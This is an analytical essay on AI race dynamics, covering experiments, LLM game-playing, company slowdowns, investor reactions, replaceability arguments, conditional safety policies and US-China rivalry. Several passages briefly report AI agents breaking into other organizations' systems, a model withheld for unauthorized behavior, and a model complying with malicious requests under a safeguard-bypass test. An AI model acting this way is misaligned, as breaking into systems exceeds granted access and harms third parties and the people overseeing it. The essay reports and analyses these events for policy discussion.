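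Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But the share of Unsafe moves was 56 percent in both groups. The volunteers' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a gambling task, did not predict their choices. In a group the researchers added later, with a 10 percent maximum, the share of Unsafe moves was higher, at 64 percent. That gap is about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

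The rules of the game may explain why a 90 percent maximum deterred people no more than 60 percent did. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the rival always plays Safe. A player can then expect to win this many points:

| Maximum risk | Never Unsafe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A player can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move at little risk, whatever the maximum risk is. But the rival sees the move and can respond, and if both keep trying to get ahead, the risk grows. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who played Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

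The volunteers did seem to respond to each other's choices. If a player who had just played Safe had a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe next when the rival had also played Safe, the researchers' main estimate is that the chance would be about 65 percent when the rival had played Unsafe. However, they looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the chance rises to only about 57 percent, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance.

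The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being a step behind raised a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were, by the estimate, slightly more likely to play Unsafe again than those who were behind.

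A bigger limitation is that, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiment varied the danger but not the competition. Every volunteer had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. That would require a comparison group that played alone or shared the prize equally. Earlier experiments on contests come closer to showing this. According to the paper's review of them, people often take more risks when the winner gets a larger share of the rewards, though this depends on the details of the contest.

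The setback also hurt only the player who caused it. Volunteers might have been more careful if their choices had endangered strangers, or less careful because they would not have suffered the harm themselves.

### Language models as players

A follow-up in August 2026 did vary the number of competitors, but its players were language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the two-player game with seven models, then ran races of three to five players with some models. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored the paper, so it is not an independent check of their first study.

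Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for one of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 averaged 22 and 33 percent. The human volunteers averaged 56 percent, but they differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did.

A rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For two of the Gemini models, the best predictor was the maximum risk, which had made little difference to people.

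Neither adding competitors nor falling behind had a consistent effect. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described its company's executive as strongly risk-seeking, the order reversed, and it played Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when in the lead.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model from outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its share of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story told around the same rules. A company that let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety would therefore need to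 know how its particular model behaves. The results provide very little evidence about how human executives respond to competition.

### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Players can negotiate, spy, poach researchers and sign treaties. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

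In games where all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. Players running companies told governments how important safety was, but often left safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial resources cheated.

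This evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who had written reports for only 17 of the games. They also designed the game, and they say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The frequency of races is therefore partly a result of the rules. Many of the players worked in AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where attendees probably expected a race.

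The game may be more useful for comparing agreements. Deals that players rushed near the end tended to collapse. The facilitators thought the best chances came from building trust over years and then signing treaties with thorough inspections, and they made cheating harder when players had put more effort into verification. That rule also reflects their own judgement, but a government could use the game to find weaknesses in a draft treaty without believing that it predicts how often treaties fail.

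### Signs of pressure inside companies

Executives have more at stake than £2 or a place in a role-playing game, and their lawyers, customers and staff may object. Showing that competition shortened a particular safety test requires knowing the planned schedule, the actual schedule and the reason for the change. Outsiders rarely see all three, so the public record is better evidence that companies feel pressure than of how that pressure affects their testing.

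In December 2025, weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red". According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, OpenAI told staff in internal memos to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents. The paused projects were commercial products, so the episode shows that OpenAI hurried, but not that it reduced safety testing. Google's release of Bard over its own employees' objections is better evidence of reduced safety testing, because those employees had warned about the product itself.

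In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training under certain conditions. The motive is clearer in this case, since the company itself cited competitors as the reason. Anthropic lowered a written standard because of what others might do, but that doesn't show whether its work became less careful, or by how much.

The accidents of 2026 are also weak evidence of haste. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organizations' systems. Google's model did so during a test of its hacking ability, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration in a similar test run by an outside firm. Companies under less pressure might have set up their tests more carefully, but they might have made the same mistakes with a technology this new.

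### Companies that slowed down

Competition leaves developers some choice, since OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. It paused some of its training in August and again in September. KTVU reports that on 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capabilities against its unauthorized behavior.

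Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay would be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

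The cost of OpenAI's restraint is hard to separate from the effects of its other troubles. On 4 December, the Israeli newspaper Globes, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown for two months and was about 20 percent below the company's internal target. The report attributed this partly to a lukewarm reception for a newer model, GPT-6.2, and did not mention the pauses. Customers might have spent more if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule, or the model might have caused an accident that drove them away.

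Globes also reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in AI tools for coding and office work. The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic gained from OpenAI's caution. Anthropic's annualized revenue (the current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July, before any of the pauses. An analysts' estimate put it at about $81 billion at the end of October. That is roughly $8 billion of growth a month before the pauses and $5 billion a month after them, so growth did not speed up when OpenAI held back.

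Anthropic's own delay will take longer to cost it money, because starting to train a model six weeks late loses sales only from the date the model would otherwise have been released. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

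The delay is small, however, compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. WSOC-TV also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as at the old pace.

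Another of Anthropic's commitments gives a rough idea of how much competition keeps a company from slowing down when it wants to. Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successor. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. The proposed wait is about four to six times as long. Competition is the obvious explanation for the difference, though the company may also want to try a short wait before a long one. If competition is the reason, Anthropic can be somewhat cautious alone but would accept much more caution if its rivals had to match it.

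### How investors reacted

Investors could take away even this limited choice by refusing to fund a company that slows down. Many of them have a stake in fast progress. In September, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) that optimism about AI had been the main cause of the past year's stock market gains.

Before Anthropic's listing, finanzen.ch's *Warten auf Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reported that the company would discuss with potential investors the effect of a slower pace of new models. The listing moved from October to November, but people familiar with the matter said Anthropic had decided on the delay before the public debate about safety began.

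Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $93.5 billion, the most of any company in history, according to *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Investors bought the shares even though they knew its chief executive wanted the industry to slow down. He had not yet announced that Anthropic would delay a model.

The price then moved sharply in both directions:

| Date | Share price |
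|---|---|
| 19 November, issue price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 |
| 30 November, close on the day of the announcement | $106.45 |

It is unclear whether the 15.9 percent rise on 30 November was a reward for caution. The shares had already risen 24 percent between their low on 25 November and the close two days later, before Amodei announced anything. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives three other possible causes for the rise on the 30th: reports of a coming announcement about encryption, speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and Anthropic's entry that day into MSCI's stock indexes. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, regardless of a company's safety policy. A second article on the same site, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), suggests that investors may also have thought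 a company that put safety before speed would fare better with regulators, but it concludes that outsiders can't tell which factor mattered most.

The earlier fall is no better evidence against caution. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributes it to a wider loss of confidence in technology shares, as investors worried that AI spending was not producing returns quickly enough. One portfolio manager thought investors saw nothing wrong with Anthropic itself and were "just skeptical of this market."

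One company's share price over two weeks therefore can't show whether investors like or dislike safety measures. Investors may even have punished the delay, since the price might have risen further without it. But the episode counts against the claim that investors make any slowdown impossible, because Anthropic announced one eleven days after listing and ended the day worth about $1.4 trillion.

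Investors may be less patient with a longer delay. The Korea Times put Anthropic's value at about 40 times its sales over the previous year, a price that makes sense only if sales grow very quickly. If investors were eventually willing to pay only ten times sales, Anthropic's sales would have to quadruple to support that valuation. A six-week delay would hardly affect that growth, but a delay that let a rival take a large share of the market could prevent it.

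### Whether only leaders and the frightened slow down

A skeptic could accept all these cases and still argue that companies slow down only when they are far ahead or have just had an accident. If so, companies would be least likely to slow down voluntarily when the public most needs them to, in a close race before the first disaster.

The cases do not fit the first half of this claim. OpenAI was not far ahead when it paused its training and halted a release, and by December its revenue was lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic was doing better commercially, but its lead was months at most, judging by Amodei's own account of how close American developers are to one another. A larger lead would make caution easier, as the race models predict, but these companies showed some caution without one.

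Accidents explain more of the slowdowns. OpenAI's pauses followed its discovery in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because the company acted on its researchers' warnings before releasing the model. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, but it had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organizations. All these slowdowns came within about four months of those disclosures. Perhaps accidents anywhere in the industry make restraint easier by alarming employees, rivals and legislators at the same time.

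Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI. It delayed its training only after OpenAI had paused and withdrawn a model, much as the volunteers in the experiment were more likely to play Safe after a rival had done so. This would support the view that developers are in a stag hunt. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and he presented the delay as a step Anthropic was taking on its own.

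There are too few cases, all from 2026, to separate these explanations. The slowdowns were also short. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September but had released a newer model to customers by early December. None of the slowdowns required a company to let a rival go first.

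## The case for joining the race in order to make it safer

A person can believe that competition makes AI more dangerous and still start a company that competes. Anthropic's founders did, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes the outcome safer than it would otherwise be.
3. Staying at the frontier takes commercial success, because training the best models costs so much.
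4. So a careful group should build powerful AI and sell it.

The case for joining the race is a replaceability argument, in which you judge an action by what other people would do if you refused. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. He thought Anthropic could make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. In his September essay, he described a "middle way" between not building AI, which he thought would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it too fast, which he thought would be reckless.

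The first premise is more plausible as a claim that powerful AI will arrive than as a claim about when. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. A careful company that brings those models forward by a year takes away some of that time, even if the models were coming anyway.

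### How good practice spreads

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the second premise in practice. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt, and its reputation for caution attracts staff and customers, so rivals have a reason to match it. He says this relies on "market-like forces" and does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will name whatever they think the company wants to hear, and so mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

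The mechanism is plausible because few people can do this research and companies compete hard for them. It should work best for cheap practices. If a practice costs a rival $5 million a year but helps it keep three researchers worth $3 million each, the rival gains by copying it. But delaying a flagship model by six months could cost billions, more than a handful of recruits would be worth.

The case of embedded evaluators fits this pattern. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would admit them too. The race to the top worked quickly here, but according to Mowshowitz, the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

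Slowing down has spread less well. Romero lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who supported the September essay. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei. Google may have finished training those models before the essay appeared, so the releases are weak evidence that Google ignored it.

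### The cost of being in front

Amodei admits that the strategy has a built-in conflict, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes, though he thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is bad. Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of these practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can compete on safety practices from second place in the race to superintelligence. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that a company that is not leading can still push others to improve, though less powerfully.

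A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two men disagree about. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if no careful newcomer joins the race. A newcomer that did join would have a one-in-four chance of building powerful AI first, and its system would be half as dangerous as a rival's.

| Effect of the newcomer | Risk if it wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
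| Rivals carry on as before | 10% | 20% | 17.5% |
| Everyone hurries, and risks rise by a fifth | 12% | 24% | 21% |
| Everyone hurries, but rivals copy practices that cut their risk by a quarter | 12% | 18% | 16.5% |

Joining helps in the first and third rows and does harm in the second. Amodei believes the industry's situation is close to the third row. Mowshowitz doubts that the practices rivals copy are good enough to make up for the faster pace. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think, those practices would hardly reduce the risk, and the newcomer's main effect would be to make the danger arrive sooner.

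A careful company in second place can make the leader less safe by narrowing its lead. In the race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0.6, a careful company that cuts the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 also cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to about 0.17. A leader might mind losing to a careful rival less than to a careless one, which would weaken the effect. But a company that wants to avoid adding any pressure has to stay well behind, where it may have little influence.

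Anthropic gave up a chance to go first when it held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for roughly six months, according to Amodei in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. OpenAI's ChatGPT then set off the commercial race anyway, so Anthropic's restraint probably delayed the race a little but could not prevent it.

Acting on the third premise also changes the company. Karpf noted that Anthropic, before its listing, was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Shareholders who buy on that expectation will want growth. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

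### George and the keener chemist

The English philosopher Bernard Williams published a famous case about replaceability in 1973, which the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* reproduces. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the research will continue without him, and the next candidate would do it with more zeal.

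Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would tell George to take the job. Williams objected to the doctrine of negative responsibility, which makes people answerable for what others do (*Utilitarianism and Integrity*, Pomona College, 2021). He also thought this reasoning was incompatible with integrity, because George would have to drop his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans made that the efficient choice.

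Amodei differs from George because he expects AI to cure diseases and does not want it abolished. George's case fits an employee who thinks the work might kill everyone, such as Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026.

Even someone who counts only consequences has to compare what would happen if George took the job with what would happen if he refused it. Suppose the keener chemist would develop ten weapons a year and George only four, so that George prevents six by taking the job. If the laboratory dismisses anyone who develops fewer than nine, he can prevent only one. If it also creates an extra post for George and hires the keener chemist anyway, George's nine weapons are added to the other chemist's ten.

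A careful AI company faces both complications. It has to keep up with its rivals to stay at the frontier, so it can't move as slowly as it might like. It also doesn't replace a rival. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic's founders left, so there was one more frontier developer. Anthropic may still have improved matters by drawing money and researchers away from less careful companies, or by changing how those companies behave. But the claim that somebody else would have done the work anyway is not enough to show that it did.

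### From opposing a pause to asking for a speed limit

Amodei has consistently opposed a halt to AI development, but his view of slowing down has changed. When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, for reasons that did not depend on competition. He later explained that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so developers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

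In another interview before the 2026 essays on pacing, he did cite competition, saying that stopping the technology was impossible partly because of foreign adversaries and partly because trillions of dollars of capital worked against even a slight slowdown. He still defended racing in January 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by arguing that others would go ahead regardless.

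Amodei changed his mind on regulation first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that Anthropic had earlier favored laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, because stricter rules written in advance might miss the real dangers. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules modelled on aviation regulation. An independent body would test the most powerful models, and the government could block their release.

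In September he wrote that the industry had to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. By the end of November he was proposing a legal speed limit on using AI to build its successors, and Anthropic had delayed its next training run. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

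Competition had not eased between 2023 and late 2026, but by Amodei's account the models had become more dangerous and developers could learn more from studying them. A more cynical explanation for his support of a slowdown is that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI by then, and a company in front has more to gain from a slower race. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage. Both explanations fit what he did. They would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic fell behind and he still wanted everyone to slow down.

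### Rules that depend on rivals

People disagree about how firm Anthropic's pledge to pause was before the company dropped it from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post by someone who took significant responsibility for the rewrite, says the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was to blame for making the commitments seem firmer than that. One commenter pointed to an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay "if needed" and mentioned no exception based on what rivals did.

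The reasoning behind version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) resembles the advice to George. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. The new one focuses on the total risk from all developers. It is sensible for a government to care about total risk, but a company applying this standard has to predict what its rivals will do, and it profits if the prediction favors going ahead.

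An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
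| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

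"Highly capable" refers to a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 set that threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

The first two commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Race models predict the most danger in that situation, and it may also be the most likely one, since Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in that case. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, and in the July version of the policy it says it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the table does not cover. Its delayed training run suggests that it is serious about this, but it has promised only to consider a pause.

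OpenAI adopted a different kind of clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced changes to the rules it uses to manage severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the four conditions. OpenAI would first have to:

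- check rigorously that the risks really are different from before
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
- judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the total danger of severe harm
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective"

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The requirement to tell the public is valuable because a company that lowered its standards quietly would face less pressure to explain itself. The third condition is weaker than it looks, for a reason the philosopher Jonathan Glover explained in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It".

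In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. At first each bandit steals one person's bowl. Later the bandits develop scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice.

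Suppose a careless release creates a 5 percent chance of a severe attack, and five other developers respond by loosening their safeguards. If each adds half a percentage point, each might honestly judge that it has not meaningfully increased the risk, but together they have raised it to 7.5 percent. Companies could avoid this by assessing what would happen if every developer made the same adjustment.

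Glover's bandit example doesn't settle George's case. If another bandit would have taken the same beans, a bandit who stays home saves the villagers nothing. This excuse for joining the raid depends on whether there really is a replacement and whether staying home might persuade others to do the same.

### When every developer reasons this way

Anyone who thinks they are more careful than the current leader can make the argument for joining the race. In a 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI development, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new company made it easier for the next founder to argue that someone would build powerful AI anyway.

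People who overrate their own caution are the most likely to act on the argument for joining. Suppose ten groups consider starting a company, and none of them would make AI safer. Each group has an 80 percent chance of judging this correctly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, and on average two will. A founder who feels sure of being more careful than the others should therefore ask for outside opinions, preferably from people who won't own shares in the company.

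Conditional promises have a similar problem. Suppose every developer adopted the second of Anthropic's commitments. If all of them already had strong protections, each would have to keep them, but if none did, the condition would not apply and none would have to improve. The promises would create a stag hunt, in which a good outcome and a bad one are both stable. They could help maintain the good outcome, but developers would still need a way to reach it, such as a company that goes first or a law that binds them all. Anthropic's policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer.

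### The three tests applied

The first test is whether a strategist looks for what sustains the competition. Amodei does so in part. He says commercial incentives make the risks worse, and that companies would need government support for some legally difficult forms of coordination. But the five principles in his November essay cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. All five concern what developers do, not who owns them or how investors fund them, although he had earlier named capital as a main obstacle to slowing down.

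He does better than his critics sometimes suggest on the second test, whether he compares remedies that would change the competition with those that leave it alone. A speed limit that binds every developer would reduce the reward for haste. According to Mowshowitz, he also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. His treatment of a full stop is much thinner. He gives three reasons against one: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Only the first bears on whether stopping is feasible, since the other two concern whether it is desirable. That first reason assumes that authoritarian states would not stop too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and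 Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. To show that such a ban is infeasible, he would need to estimate what would happen if governments seriously tried to agree on one.

The third test is whether the advice would change if competition were weaker. The advice on the pace of development would change, since Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model when it has a clear lead. It is less clear whether the advice to build powerful AI at all would change. Competition can't be Amodei's whole case for building it, since two of his three reasons for continuing would still hold if Anthropic had no rivals. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how he would discover this. Mowshowitz also wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether he would favor an indefinite pause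 if it included every relevant developer.

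## Rivalry between the United States and China as a reason not to change competition

Amodei's first reason for not stopping AI development is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In Washington this is also a common argument against restraining American developers: China will not stop, so the United States must not hold its own companies back. The conclusion needs four claims:

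1. China is racing for the same goal as the United States.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive advantage.
3. Restraint at home would cost the United States its lead.
4. The two countries could not agree to slow down together, because neither could check what the other was doing.

Without the last claim, the argument would support negotiating with China as much as racing it.

### The case for an American lead

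Anthropic, itself an AI developer, makes the fullest case for keeping the US ahead. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the US has tightened its controls on advanced chips and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic's main fear is automated repression. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI might remove that need. A Chinese lead could also let the Chinese military be the first to use a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own.

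Anthropic thinks a long lead is possible because China lacks chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It says Chinese labs keep up by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it cites a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

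Anthropic asks for stricter export controls, action against distillation and more sales of American AI abroad, but it does not conclude that America should regulate its developers less. It warns that in a close race companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. On this view, a lead is valuable partly because it allows time for caution, and a government that never used that time would lose much of the benefit.

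American officials have gone further. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) trace the argument through the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which aims at "dominance in this global race" and calls for removing regulatory barriers. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American labs' technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

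### What China is aiming for

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programs nor public statements or conduct that clearly point to such a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of this narrative.

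There is little evidence either way on whether China's government is racing to build superintelligence. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of Chinese state investment in AI and chips, but also to a national plan that stresses using AI throughout the economy. A government could want both without trying to build superintelligence first. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, but he does not speak for the Communist Party. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia may sell there, which might mean that Beijing is in no hurry or that it wants its own chip industry before it races. A secret program would also leave few public signs.

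The China argument could hold even if China isn't racing to build superintelligence, because Chinese labs that were only trying to sell better products could still overtake the United States if it stopped. But China's aims matter a great deal for diplomacy. A government that wants prosperity and control at home has less to give up in a treaty than one whose plans depend on reaching superintelligence first.

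### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched o1 four months later. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

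Some technological leads last. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed hard to copy for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how. This is why Anthropic bases its case on chips. It also argues that AI now helps to build better AI, so an advantage in computing power could compound. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, and think rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. Nobody has enough evidence to settle this question, which is probably the crux of the dispute about leads.

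If a lead were decisive, gaining it would be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining lasting superiority. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still seems speculative, but they think an attack would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving itself rapidly. The winner might also lose control of its own system, in which case neither country would have won.

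### What restraint would cost

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. But as he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Carmakers had years to adapt to those, while AI companies measure their leads in months. His argument also applies better to testing and disclosure rules than to a speed limit, which is meant to slow developers down.

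The effect on America's lead over China depends on the kind of restraint. Suppose American labs are six months ahead. A rule that delays every release by three months, while research continues, cuts the lead in released models to three months, where it stays. A rule that slows research by a quarter ends the lead in two years if China keeps its pace. But if half of China's progress comes from copying American models, China slows down too, and the lead lasts four years. Anthropic's complaint about distillation therefore supports part of its opponents' case. Some rules would protect the lead, such as a duty to guard models against theft, because security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers, according to Arbel and Tokson.

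Companies have also used the China argument against rules that have little to do with speed. According to the AI Now Institute, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. Meanwhile, China was toughening antitrust enforcement against its own large companies, including Alibaba and Tencent.

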